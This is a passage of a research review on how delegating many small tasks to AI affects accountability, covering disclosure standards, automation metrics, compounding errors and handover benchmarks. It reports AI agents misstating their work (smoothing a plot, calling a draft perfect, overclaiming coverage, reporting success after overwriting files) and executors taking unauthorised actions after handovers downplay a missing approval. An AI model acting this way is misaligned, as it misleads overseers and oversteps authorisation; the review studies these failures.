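Critics of the theory can fairly object that much professional work has no such statement to prove and no test to pass. Splitting the task helps only partly, as the insulation search shows. The analyst could specify the databases and search terms, then check that the system had used them. The analyst could also easily verify that duplicates had been removed, and read a sample of the rejected studies to see whether the system had applied the criteria properly. But the analyst would still have to judge whether the search terms were right. Splitting usefully separates that judgement from the routine work around it, but doesn't make the judgement checkable. Mistakes can also arise in how the parts fit together, even when each part has passed its checks.

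Tomašev and colleagues accept that some work is hard to verify and propose other safeguards for it. The delegator can choose a recipient with a good record, pay for close supervision or hire an outside expert to assess the result. For matters of taste, such as a logo, a human should state their preferences and refine them over several rounds. To handle disputes, they propose that the recipient post a financial bond before starting. The work counts as successful unless the delegator challenges it within a set period by depositing the same amount. A panel of human experts or AI agents then decides who keeps the money. An error found after that period still damages the recipient's reputation.

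This would discourage careless work but do little for the analyst. A delegator can challenge only a fault they have noticed, and a list of forty plausible titles doesn't show which studies are missing. By the time another researcher found them, the challenge period would probably be over and the ministry might already have changed its grants.

A stricter answer is that people should do such work themselves. But a person who searches the literature alone can also overlook studies without knowing it, and the same rule would stop senior scientists from giving the job to students. Analysts who do the search themselves do know why they chose each search term and can defend their choices. Those who delegate it could keep some of this advantage by choosing the terms and leaving the rest to AI.

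### Applying software practice to research

Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite (2026), in *TRACE*, try to bring the discipline of software teams to research as a whole, including the parts that no test can settle. They searched for studies of how such teams work and had language models screen more than 9,000 records. The models extracted 2,139 practices from 617 papers and sorted them into groups, from which the two researchers formed five principles:

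| Principle | What it requires | In the insulation report |
|---|---|---|
| Track records | Record what happened, in what order and why | Note that the system chose the search terms |
| Review against sources | Compare each output with a source or an explicit criterion | Compare the extracted figures with the studies |
| Accept independently | Separate producing work from deciding to accept it | Don't let the system that made the table approve it |
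| Control transitions | Require checks and authorisation before work moves on | Settle the list of studies before pooling their results |
| Evaluate corrections | Keep an error open until the correction has worked everywhere | Trace a corrected figure through the table, text and summary |

TRACE differs from GAIDeT mainly in timing. Authors fill in a GAIDeT declaration when the paper is finished, whereas they use TRACE while they are still working and can change their minds. An accompanying program, TRACE-OS, records the instructions researchers gave an agent, the agent's choices, the checks, and who accepted the result. Work stays marked as unaccepted until someone accepts it. The aim is to pace a project by people's attention rather than by how fast AI produces material.

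Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite say in their third principle that accepting work means taking accountability for it. But they leave a large gap by letting researchers delegate the acceptance to another agent or an automatic process, as long as it is independent of the one that did the work. The researchers remain accountable for that decision. Programmers do something similar when they accept a change because all the tests have passed, but a person can read a test and see exactly what the code had to do. A researcher who asked one AI system to accept another's literature review might know little about the review despite having a complete record of its approval.

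The evidence for TRACE is thin so far. Its principles summarise what software teams report doing, which may not be what works, and language models did much of the sorting. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite have used the system for their own projects and plan a pilot study comparing research teams that work with and without it. They expect it to help most where the work is highly codified, and less for someone who works alone for a short time with little help from AI. In the insulation report, it would suit extracting the figures better than deciding what the pooled estimate means for the ministry.

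## The view that small delegations add up to automating the whole

The analyst with the insulation report could satisfy all four views described so far by listing the tasks delegated to AI, accepting responsibility for the whole report, using an approved tool for each task and running every available check. According to the fifth view, AI might still have made the report.

### The argument in four premises

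Several works contain parts of this argument. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Each delegated subtask looks minor, and the result passes the test for that subtask.
2. People gradually delegate the choices that join the subtasks as well, such as what to do next and which result to use.
3. Records that list delegated tasks don't show how much a person has delegated in total.
4. Rules apply to single tasks or to the final signature, and none limits the total.

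The conclusion is that a person can sign work in which AI made every decision, without breaking any rule.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a decision, a conceptual question that no survey can settle. A defender of the other views could count each of the analyst's four approvals as a human decision. Supporters of the fifth view would answer that the analyst approved forty titles without knowing what else the search could have found, so the system decided which studies counted.

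The third premise is also mostly conceptual, because tasks have no common unit for adding them up. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research*, a set of slides by Seghers, Weaver and Perkins (2026) from a session of the Vancouver conference, quotes a published GAIDeT declaration that gives amounts for some tasks. The delegated tasks were optimising less than 10% of the code, proofreading and editing 25% of the manuscript, translating questionnaires and reformatting "certain sentences". A reader can't add a percentage of the code to a percentage of the manuscript, and neither figure shows who chose the analysis.

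The rules support the fourth premise only in part. An author can tick tasks in all eight stages of GAIDeT without exceeding any limit. In the later phases of Utah's pilot, the named prescriber may never have seen the request. English solicitors have less freedom, since their regulator expects them to exercise professional judgement on AI-produced work and may act if someone unauthorised is setting strategy. A solicitor who left every decision to AI would probably be breaking the rules, so the argument's conclusion is too broad.

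The first two premises need evidence. A subtask's result can pass its own test and still fail the user, as *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) argues about AI systems that analyse company documents for investors. Such a system can retrieve the right figure, which is easy to verify, but the figure may have no effect on the recommendation, which is all the user sees. How often this happens is an empirical question. The second premise matters even more, because AI has not made every decision if the analyst still chooses what happens between the subtasks.

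### How people delegate the choices between tasks

People sometimes delegate these choices because they are short of time. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) gives the example of a manager who accepts AI-generated summaries because there are too many meetings. The manager still decides what to do after each meeting, but the system selects which remarks the manager hears about.

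Software can also take over many such choices at once. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (Zhang, 2026) describes scholar-skill, a set of 26 AI skills that Zhang, a sociologist, built for social scientists. A coordinating program takes a project through 18 phases, from the first idea to the submitted paper, with 53 quality checks and five points where work stops until it meets a minimum standard. If any phase requires another analysis and the data are available, the system writes the code, runs it and adds the result to the manuscript. The author has no analysis left to do, and so no longer has to decide whether an extra test is worth running.

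Zhang stresses that scholar-skill only produces options, which the researcher must evaluate. But a researcher who always accepts the first option could pass the same 53 checks as one who evaluates the options. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research*, a set of slides by Weaver, Perkins and Seghers (2026) for another Vancouver session, discusses systems in which a supervising agent picks the specialist agents. Readers would learn very little about such a system from the name of one chatbot.

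An intention can also get lost between stages. *Beyond Prompt-to-App* (2026) discusses AI tools that build teaching software from a teacher's description. Suppose the teacher wants an app that questions pupils without giving them the answers. The tool has to keep to this requirement as it chooses the type of app, plans it, codes it and checks it. Dividing the work into visible stages lets the teacher inspect each one, but the paper argues that it doesn't make the handovers accountable. The teacher would also need to know at which stage the tool inferred a requirement and what a template added.

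In interpretive research, the loss may not look like an error. *AI Sprints* (2025) warns that when a language model labels the themes in a set of texts, the labels seem plausible because they match common sense. The analysis can then drift towards theories that already dominate the model's training data. The warning is based on one researcher's reflections on working with AI. Like the other examples, it shows how people can lose control of the choices between tasks, but not how many do.

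### A threshold that counts minor uses together

Weaver and colleagues' draft global standard for research articles directly addresses the accumulation of small delegations. It proposes that authors disclose AI use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting. To decide whether a use is substantive, authors should ask whether a peer in their discipline would reasonably need to know about it to understand how the research was done or assess its reliability.

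Authors should consider, in particular, whether AI shaped or made decisions that expert researchers would normally make, how far it affected the meaning, interpretation or results, and how repeated uses add up, "even when each individual use seems minor". Spellchecking, formatting and similar help generally need no disclosure.

The version shown in Vancouver in May already mentioned cumulative influence. The July draft added the words about minor uses and clarified that a delegated expert decision counts even if a researcher later validated the result. Under this rule, the insulation analyst couldn't leave out the search because they had approved the titles. The wording may still change, since Weaver, Seghers and colleagues (2026), in *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure*, expected to keep refining the draft into early 2027.

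Weaver and colleagues considered and rejected a numerical threshold. They argue that a number is meaningful only if there is a reasonably objective way to calculate it, and they see no single or clear way to calculate what proportion of research outcomes AI influenced. In the insulation report, for example, AI worked on 100% of the four subtasks, might have written 90% of the sentences in the final version, and gave 0% of the four approvals. Each figure could be accurate, and the analyst could choose whichever looked best.

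The cumulative clause helps authors decide whether to disclose, but doesn't require them to describe the cumulative effect. An author who concludes that ten minor uses add up to something substantive would list them under the standard's task categories, and the reader would again see the individual uses but not their combined effect. The author also has to assess that effect, possibly from memory.

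At the Vancouver session on accountability, Mike Perkins, one of the draft's authors, suggested asking which research decisions the authors had handed off. Weaver and colleagues also presented a "verification ladder" with four rungs: accepting responsibility, inspecting the output, checking the process and evidence, and reproducing or cross-checking the result. The insulation analyst reached only the second rung. If the analyst disclosed the rung for each delegated decision, an editor could see how little the analyst had checked without anyone calculating a percentage.

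### A formula for the automated share

In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), who work at the AI lab of the bank Santander, do propose a number, but for companies rather than journals. Their protocol helps an organisation decide which roles to automate. It scores each role on four risks, such as losing unwritten expertise, and recommends one of four outcomes: AI takes over the role ("automate"), AI does the work and a person supervises ("hybrid"), AI assists and a person decides ("augment"), or a person keeps the role ("preserve").

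The protocol deals with accumulation in two ways. Within a role, several moderate risks can add up. A role that scores 0.65 on all four risks stays below the limit of 0.70 for each, but fails a final check because its weighted average exceeds 0.60. Across a process, subtasks that are each safe to automate can together leave the organisation unable to do the work by hand. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues call this automation debt, by analogy with the technical debt that builds up when programmers take shortcuts. They measure it as:

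automated share = minutes spent on automated subtasks ÷ minutes spent on all subtasks

The protocol issues a warning if the share is 0.80 or more, unless regulation requires human involvement in at least one subtask.

The example is a loan application with five steps: digitising documents, verifying identity, fetching the credit record, scoring the application (underwriting) and generating the offer. Each step takes about the same time. If the bank automates all five, the automated share is 5 ÷ 5 = 1.00 and the warning appears, even though each step passed its own assessment. In a second version, the law requires the bank to be able to explain a refusal, so a person supervises the underwriting. The share falls to 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80, which still reaches the threshold, but the warning is cancelled because the supervision is legally required.

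An advantage of measuring time instead of counting tasks is that splitting a ten-minute task into ten one-minute tasks doesn't change the automated share. The protocol also calculates the share for each part of a process, so a fully automated department can trigger a warning even if the whole process stays below 0.80.

Small changes to the loan example reveal larger problems. The first two rows of this table come from the paper, and the others apply its formula to new cases. The last two are hypothetical cases in which digitising takes 30 minutes, identity checks 10, the credit record 5, underwriting 5 and the offer 10, and no law requires a human step.

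| Version of the process | Who decides on the loan | Automated share | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five steps automated | AI | 1.00 | Yes |
| Underwriting supervised because the law requires it | AI, with a supervisor | 0.80 | No |
| The same supervision, but no law requires it | AI, with a supervisor | 0.80 | Yes |
| All five steps supervised, but no law requires it | AI, with a supervisor | 0.00 | No |
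| Unequal times, only underwriting automated | AI | 5 ÷ 60 = 0.08 | No |
| Unequal times, everything except underwriting automated | A person | 55 ÷ 60 = 0.92 | Yes |

The last two rows show the effect of measuring minutes instead of judgement. The bank gets a warning when a person makes the decision that matters most to the applicant, but not when AI makes it. The second and third rows describe identical work, but only one triggers a warning. The legal exception also doesn't depend on whether the supervisor has the time or information to disagree with the AI.

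The fourth row is the biggest problem for the fifth view. AI does everything in that row, but the automated share is zero because the formula doesn't count supervised work as automated. The insulation report would also score zero, since the analyst approved every step.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues describe the measure as showing how much of a process an organisation can no longer operate manually. It is better suited to measuring that than to identifying who made the decisions. They acknowledge that it covers only the density of automation and suggest weighting it by risk in future. Experts at the lab chose the thresholds, and a study comparing the protocol with past automation decisions has no results yet. The formula therefore partly confirms what Weaver and colleagues feared, because the total it lets anyone calculate is not the one the person signing needs to know.

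### A line through every stage

Zhang's own theory implies that the total matters less than the kind of work people delegate. It sorts tasks by two properties. Codifiability is how far someone can break the task down into explicit rules. Tacit knowledge is what experienced people know but can't fully put into words, such as which questions specialists consider settled. Zhang's advice is to delegate codifiable work and keep the work that depends on tacit knowledge:

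| Task | Codifiable | Tacit knowledge | Delegate it? | In the insulation report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature synthesis | High | Low | Yes | Summarise the forty studies |
| Method selection and code | High | Medium | Yes, with oversight | Choose and program the pooling method |
| Running the analysis | High | Low | Yes | Pool the figures |
| Drafting | Medium | Medium | Partially | Write the text |
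| Forming the question | Low | High | AI assists only | Decide whether to study warmth as well as bills |
| Developing theory | Low | Very high | No | Explain why savings fell short of predictions |
| Judgement about the field | None | Extreme | Never | Know which studies specialists distrust |

Every stage of a project, including planning a study and analysing data, contains both human work and work for AI. On this account, an analyst could delegate part of every stage without ever automating the whole project, as long as a person kept the judgements.

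It is hard to decide which subtasks can be delegated. Zhang's table lists literature synthesis as one that can, but Zhang also writes that AI doesn't know what matters in the literature or which findings are credible. In the insulation report, the answer depended on that judgement. An analyst following the table could treat the search as routine and, in good faith, delegate the judgement along with it. Zhang bases the theory on the scholar-skill system and hasn't tested it. Zhang also recommends that authors report which parts of their work AI helped with, but the article's own AI disclosure doesn't identify those parts, though it states that Zhang reviewed all the content.

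Researchers have begun to measure how well AI does some of the work that people keep for themselves when they delegate. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions while a separate coding agent ran the experiments, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. A model that matches the best human expert's score with half the computing power counts as having twice the expert's skill at choosing experiments. This measures part of what Zhang calls planning, which is supposed to need a lot of tacit knowledge. However, the researchers had chosen the problems, and each attempt had a measurable score, which the insulation report lacks.

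People still seem to be better than AI at proposing research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with the papers that human researchers in the same areas later published. The proposals fell well short of the human communities' research taste, and they matched human papers far more often on problems and motivations than on concrete approaches and plans. This is roughly the reverse of what one would expect from Zhang's table, in which choosing the question is reserved for people but AI can help choose the method. However, the benchmark uses what researchers did next as the standard, so a better idea that nobody pursued would score lower.

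If AI gets better at planning and interpretation, people will have good reasons to delegate more of the work that Zhang wants them to keep, and each delegation might even improve the result. That would make the second premise of the cumulative argument more plausible, and a fixed list of human tasks would need regular revision.

### Guidance control

In *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*, Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026) deny that the amount of AI involvement matters. They imagine a lead researcher who defines a problem and delegates the operations to a team of people, AI systems or both. Replacing every person on the team with AI doesn't change the lead researcher's duties.

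The lead researcher must keep guidance control, a concept from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In Stoyanov and Ilieva's version, the researcher keeps effective control of the process and responds to reasons for approving, correcting, repeating or rejecting results. The team can carry out the work, but the researcher plans it, examines it and decides what to do next.

Four symbols describe each claim *g* in a paper. O(*g*) runs from 0, if people did the work, to 1, if AI did. V(*g*) is 1 once the required verification under human control is complete. P(*g*) is 1 if the researchers present the claim as scientifically warranted, and R(*g*) is the set of people who take responsibility for it. A claim must meet this condition:

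if P(*g*) = 1, then V(*g*) = 1 and R(*g*) is not empty

O(*g*) can have any value. Researchers may therefore present a claim that AI produced entirely, provided they verified it, but not an unchecked claim that people produced. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a properly verified claim can still be false. The people responsible don't have to be able to repeat every technical step, but they must understand the essential evidence and reasoning and be ready to defend or reconsider them.

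By this standard, the insulation report fails because the analyst never examined the studies, regardless of how much of the work AI did. Guidance control also suggests a way to settle the dispute about what counts as a decision: an approval counts if the approver would have refused given a good reason to. The analyst might have rejected a list of studies about solar panels, but couldn't tell from a list of plausible titles that important studies were missing.

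The condition applies to one claim at a time, so it doesn't rule out the problem the fifth view describes. A report could contain thirty verified claims and still omit the most important finding because AI chose what to report. Guidance control ought to prevent this, but Stoyanov and Ilieva treat it as a separate, qualitative requirement and leave measuring its strength to future work. They do insist that putting a name on the work without substantive control isn't enough. Supporters of the fifth view could agree with all of this and still argue that researchers gradually lose guidance control through a series of delegations that are each reasonable.

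### The comparison with senior professionals

Many professors and law partners delegated nearly all their work long before AI and remained accountable for it, so delegating nearly everything does not make a signature meaningless. A laboratory head may not have run an experiment for twenty years, and English courts have accepted since 1883 that solicitors delegate litigation work to unqualified staff. This is the best reply to the cumulative argument because one can concede that the delegations add up and still deny that this is a problem.

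Some scientists already work with AI in this way. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz (2026), a physics professor at Harvard, describes supervising Claude through a complete theoretical calculation without touching a file. The resulting paper took two weeks instead of the usual year. Rutgers' *When Your Research Partner Is Actually Artificial Intelligence* reports a similar project by Shih, another physics professor, who says Claude Code did "all of the hands-on work" under supervision.

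Delegating to AI resembles supervising people in several respects. Responsibility has never depended on who did most of the work, and many of the difficulties are the same. Tomašev and colleagues describe these difficulties using research on organisations. A manager can oversee only so many workers, a limit known as the span of control. Under a steep authority gradient, where the senior person has much more power or experience, juniors may keep their doubts to themselves. AI agents can similarly fail to challenge a request, because they tend to please users and follow instructions.

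The comparison with academic delegation fails in other respects, starting with who makes the decisions. When a professor leaves an analysis to a doctoral student, the student decides how to do it and can explain those choices later. The tradition shows that the person who signs doesn't need to have made every decision, but not that work can be accountable when no human made them.

Human juniors also have a personal stake in the result. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that knowing they may have to answer for an action makes people more careful before anything goes wrong. When an AI agent makes a mistake, its operators may restrict or replace it, but those consequences are not part of the process that chose the action. A senior professional who replaces a team with AI therefore loses colleagues who had their own reasons to be careful.

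Pace also affects supervision. Claude produced more than 110 drafts in Schwartz's two weeks, or about eight a day, whereas a student's year of work gives a supervisor many chances to notice a wrong turn. Schwartz found that Claude had dropped one source of uncertainty from a plot and smoothed a curve to make it look better, and concluded that every step needed checking. A beginning student's work would have needed the same checking, but Claude handed over a complete draft after three days and called it perfect, which a student wouldn't have done.

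Schwartz considered expertise in the field essential for judging Claude's accuracy. Senior professionals usually gained their expertise by doing the tasks they now delegate. The precedent therefore better justifies delegation by a professor who has done such calculations for decades than by an analyst who has never pooled the results of several studies. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* argues that institutions that delegate to AI still need people with the training to answer for what it does.

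Schwartz and Shih also disclosed that AI had carried out the whole project under their direction, so readers of their papers can take that into account and ask what each of them checked. The insulation analyst gave four separate approvals but never told the ministry how much they added up to, and may not even have noticed.

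## Does checking every part amount to checking the whole?

The report could still be wrong even if the analyst had opened the studies, compared every figure and read the draft line by line before giving those four approvals. Careful reviewers miss some errors, and some errors aren't in any single subtask.

### How small error rates add up

If q is the probability that a step contains an error nobody catches, the step is free of such errors with probability 1 − q. All n steps of a piece of work are free of them with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of at least one undetected error in the whole is therefore:

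1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose AI makes an error in 5% of steps. A reviewer who catches 90% of these errors lowers the error rate to 0.5% per step, which leaves about a 10% chance that a 20-step task contains an error. A reviewer who catches only half of them leaves about a 40% chance.

| Number of steps | No review | Reviewer catches 50% | Reviewer catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 10% | 2% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% | 10% |
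| 100 | 99% | 92% | 39% |

To reduce the risk for 20 steps to about 1%, the reviewer would have to catch 99% of the errors, which is hard for anyone prone to automation bias. The formula also treats all errors alike, so a misspelt street name counts as much as a wrong pooled estimate.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that an error in one step doesn't change the chance of an error in another. Real errors often cluster, because an AI system that misunderstands a request may get several steps wrong at once. For the same average error rate, clustering makes it less likely that the work contains any error, but faulty work then contains more of them. In the extreme case, where all 20 steps are right or all 20 are wrong, the chance of an error in the whole falls from 40% to 2.5% with q at 2.5%.

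Correlated errors do more harm when they affect both the work and its check, as when an agent writes the tests for its own code. Such a check will catch fewer errors than its results on other work suggest.

### Errors that belong to no single step

The formula also assumes that every error sits inside a step, where a good enough reviewer could find it. Suppose the ministry wants to know whether its insulation grants save households more than the programme costs. The analyst splits the question into three subtasks:

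1. **Find the average saving.** The studies put it at £120 a year for each insulated home.
2. **Count the grants.** The ministry's register shows that it awarded 50,000.
3. **Multiply and compare.** The total saving is £6 million a year and the programme costs £5.5 million a year, so the grants pay for themselves.

The analyst checks the three subtasks against the studies, the register and a calculator, and all are correct. But 10,000 of the households awarded a grant never had the work done. The saving of £120 applies to only 40,000 homes, so the total is £4.8 million and the programme costs more than it saves. To find the error, someone has to ask whether the first two figures describe the same homes, and none of the subtasks includes that question.

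Software agents can fail when a later step relies on something that is no longer true. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gives the example of an agent that replaces lines 40 to 52 of a file after the text has shifted by one line. The agent overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. In an example from *RevGuard* (2026), an agent changes a paper's title while a co-author revises a section of the same file. The agent then saves its earlier copy with the new title, overwriting the co-author's revision. The file still compiles and has the title the user asked for.

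Parts can also be correct but in the wrong place. *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026) tested agents that convert clinical trial protocols into structured data. In one of the five main types of failure, the agent found the content but linked it incorrectly, for example by listing an endpoint (an outcome the trial measures) under the wrong objective. A reviewer who compared only each endpoint's wording with the protocol would miss this error.

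A mistake in dividing the work is even harder to notice, because every later step follows from it. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), researchers secretly altered an agent's plan just after the agent had recorded it. The agent followed the altered plan to the end without objection, because it had not yet gathered any evidence that could contradict the plan. When the researchers altered a fact several steps after the agent had established it, the agent often noticed, because the search results behind the fact were still in the conversation. The researchers observed individual cases and did not measure how often each outcome occurs.

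The app-building system for teachers in *Beyond Prompt-to-App* made a similar mistake without any tampering. One user asked for a tool that would discuss originality and AI use with students. The system classed the request as "retrieval practice" and produced flashcards. These scored 95 on an automatic check of packaging and security, where the pass mark was 60. A second app also scored 95, although it lacked the five-part exercise its user had requested. Another stage of the system had recommended a manual review of both apps. The study covers only six attempts, four of which produced no usable app, but it shows how a high score on one check can be mistaken for approval of the whole.

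### Twenty edits to the same document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban and colleagues, 2026) measures how much damage builds up when nobody checks between steps. It uses DELEGATE-52, a Microsoft benchmark of 310 simulated work environments in 52 professional domains, including programming, crystallography, music notation, recipes and fiction. The documents are 3,000 to 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the model also receives other files that it doesn't need for the task.

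Judging an edit usually requires someone to write out the correct result. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing each edit with its reversal. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into one file for each type of expense, then be told to merge them again. If it did both perfectly, the result would match the original ledger. A program written for each domain compares the content of the returned document, rather than its formatting, with the original. Each run consists of ten round trips, or 20 interactions, and any damage carries over into the next edit.

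The researchers tested 19 models. By the end, the three frontier models they highlight, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had corrupted 25% of the content on average. Scores for OpenAI's models show how performance changed with newer versions, longer runs and the use of tools:

| Model | Content preserved after 2 interactions | After 20 | After 20, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 68.3% |
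| GPT 5.2 | 92.7% | 66.1% | 63.4% |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8% | 60.5% | 52.1% |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9% | 49.5% | 40.4% |

All four models did worse with the tools, which let them run code and read and write files. Damage was also greater in longer documents. GPT 5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9% of those of 10,000 tokens. Removing the unnecessary files raised its final score from 71.5% to 77.8%. In an extended test with 100 interactions, its score fell below 60%.

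Most of the damage came from a few bad round trips rather than the slow decline these averages suggest. Laban and colleagues call a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure, and such failures account for about 80% of the total damage. Frontier models also tended to corrupt content rather than delete it, so a reader who checks only whether all the entries are still there would miss much of the damage.

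The results also don't fit the independence assumption. GPT 5.4 had a critical failure in the first round trip in 13.9% of runs. If every round trip carried the same independent risk, about 78% of runs, or 1 − (1 − 0.139)^10, would have had at least one critical failure after ten round trips, but only 55.2% did. Failures were concentrated in some of the runs, probably because some documents are much harder to edit than others. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey on long-running agents, describes a similar pattern in Vending-Bench, where models run a simulated vending machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it broke down and rarely recovered. A user who sees an agent succeed several times on easy work may therefore learn little about how it will handle a hard case.

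Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* later explained what the study does not show. The benchmark stress-tested whether content survives and did not measure whether the model completed the task or satisfied the user. The tools ran in a simplified set-up that does not represent products built for particular work. Strong models lost roughly 19% to 34% of the content over 20 interactions, but less than 1% on average when the content was Python code. The note says production systems can reduce the damage through verification and human oversight. This is plausible, but the note gives no figures for such systems.

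There are two other reasons not to read the 25% as the damage a typical user would find. Some of the damage may have occurred during the reversals, which most users would never request. Also, no person reviewed the work between steps, so the study doesn't measure how much damage would remain after a review.

Models have also improved quickly. GPT-4o preserved 14.7% of the content, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 71.5%. Newer models have been tested on different tasks, so their scores aren't comparable, but the problem hasn't disappeared. In *DocOps*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 210 tasks with spreadsheets, text documents, slides and PDFs. On average, GPT-5.5 completed 72.5% of single edits but 23.7% of workflows that drew on several documents. Success was close to zero on the most complex spreadsheet workflows, in which formulas depend on one another,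 and higher on PDF tasks. This fits the idea that connections between parts cause errors, although the longer tasks also gave the agent more chances to make mistakes.

*AVCodeEdit* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol and two other recent models on 50 audio and video projects, with one new editing goal in each of three rounds. The models preserved their own edits slightly better than the source material the user had given them. More than 92% of the edits that had passed earlier checks survived, while 88% to 92% of the source material checks that the models had initially passed still passed by the third round.

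### What a handover loses

DELEGATE-52 passes on the whole document each time, but when agents work in sequence, the next agent often receives only a summary. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) used 56 small text games with hidden rules to measure how much information such summaries lose. The rules fit in a 300-character note, and with that note even the weakest model tested reached the goal in almost every attempt.

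Liu compared a single agent, which played eight times and remembered everything, with a chain of eight agents that each played once. Each agent in the chain passed the next a note of up to 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain, losing between 19% and 48% of the benefit of experience. After eight agents, the chain had reached the level that a single agent reached after about four attempts.

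Replacing the agent did no harm by itself, since a new agent given the full record did as well as one that had played throughout. Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. When each writer could consult the full record of earlier attempts, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was greatest. Asking writers to record their evidence or keep a structured list made little difference. An agent may need several attempts to work out a rule, and a note by a writer who has seen only one attempt can't contain it. The games are artificial and the notes very short, but writing each summary from the original record rather than from the last summary should also help in office work.

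A handover can also mention a problem but make it seem unimportant. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, set up a system with three stages: a reviewer that identifies a problem, a handover, and an executor that acts on the handover. In one example, the user wants to send a summary to an outside company, which requires a security approval that nobody has given. The reviewer correctly reports this, but the handover describes the approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledges that the approval is missing and tries to send the summary anyway.

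The study covers 1,296 runs in which the reviewer had identified the obstacle correctly. The executor never took a forbidden action when it received the reviewer's finding directly. After repeated summarising, 97.2% of handovers no longer presented the obstacle as a reason to stop, and the executor took a forbidden action in 31.9% of runs. When the handover described the matter as something for someone else to resolve, the figures were 76.7% and 60.8% respectively. The researchers designed these handovers to make the finding harder to preserve, and the executor couldn't consult the original policy, so the rates are little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary offices.

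In a set of damaged handovers, restoring the full description of the obstacle cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. An instruction to check for authorisation cut them to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the handovers remained damaged. Someone who checked only the executor's actions would have concluded that the system worked, but the next agent to use the same handover might not have received that instruction.

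Passing on accurate information isn't always enough either. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) found that a model can repeat a step even after receiving a correct record that the step is complete. Reports can also overstate how much work was done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents that had to delegate parts of a review to other agents with agents that had to work alone. Across 1,200 runs, the agents that delegated read more of the material, but when they left some unread, their reports could still be misleading about how much they had covered.

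Combining separately made parts caused problems long before AI. In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, Spinellis (2026) recalls that Boeing gave suppliers around the world large sections of its 787 to build, expecting them to deliver completed assemblies. Outsourcing made it harder to assemble the aircraft and to see and fix problems at their source. The programme finished nearly three years late and billions of dollars over budget. Boeing blamed too much outsourcing combined with too many other innovations, so dividing the work was only part of the cause. Spinellis, who defends delegating to AI, concludes that an organisation must keep enough expertise to specify the work, integrate the results and judge their quality.

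### When a test of the whole exists

Boeing would have found it hard to overlook aircraft sections that didn't fit together, but the insulation analyst could easily miss that figures in a finished report covered different sets of homes. Defenders of delegation can reasonably reply that errors between steps matter less if someone tests the finished product. Contract-first decomposition gives each part its own check, and the delegator can also add one for the whole.

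In computer-aided design, *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) reports how much checking the whole result helped AI agents designing three-dimensional objects. Agents that worked in a single pass declared 153 of 156 attempts finished, but 22 of these were silent failures, in which the object was valid but failed at least one requirement. When agents had to measure the object before declaring it finished, silent failures fell from 14.1% of attempts to 3.2%. Measuring the whole object can reveal a fault no matter which step caused it.

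Such tests exist where people can state in advance what the finished work must do and then observe whether it does it. Developers can run a complete program, engineers can measure a design, and accountants can check that the books balance. For office files, Jiang and colleagues wrote a program for each task that checks both the requested change and whether other specified parts of the file are intact. In an audit, these programs agreed with a human judge in 122 of 128 cases. A check on the rest of the file would have caught the lost revision in the *RevGuard* example. For reversible edits, users can also borrow DELEGATE-52's method by merging the split ledger again and comparing it with the original.

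*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines a personal assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs, which failed silently despite 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks. In the most dangerous cases, the language model turned an error into fluent, plausible text and delivered it to the user as a normal result. This was a single system, but it shows that having many tests doesn't guarantee that any of them covers the whole path from the first step to what the user reads.

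Literature reviews, legal advice and policy reports have no complete test of this kind, but a partial one may exist. The insulation analyst could compare the estimated £6 million with the change in metered energy use in homes that received a grant. That would probably reveal the missing 10,000 homes, but not an error small enough for cold weather to explain. A second analyst who answered the question independently might find more errors, but would use up much of the time delegation saved.

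## Can the person who signs off still review the work?

A check helps only if someone can carry it out and notice errors. To find the missing 10,000 homes, the analyst would have to know roughly how much energy insulation saves, remember where each figure came from and have the patience to investigate a result that looked slightly off. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" because working with AI agents weakens these abilities.

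Mitchell and colleagues trace the difficulty of reviewing an AI agent's work to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge studied people who supervise automated machinery. The more such a system can do, the less its operators practise the work and follow what is happening, so they are least prepared when the system fails and they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues think AI agents make supervision harder because the user has to both get the task done and stop the agent if it goes wrong. Agents also produce plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them.

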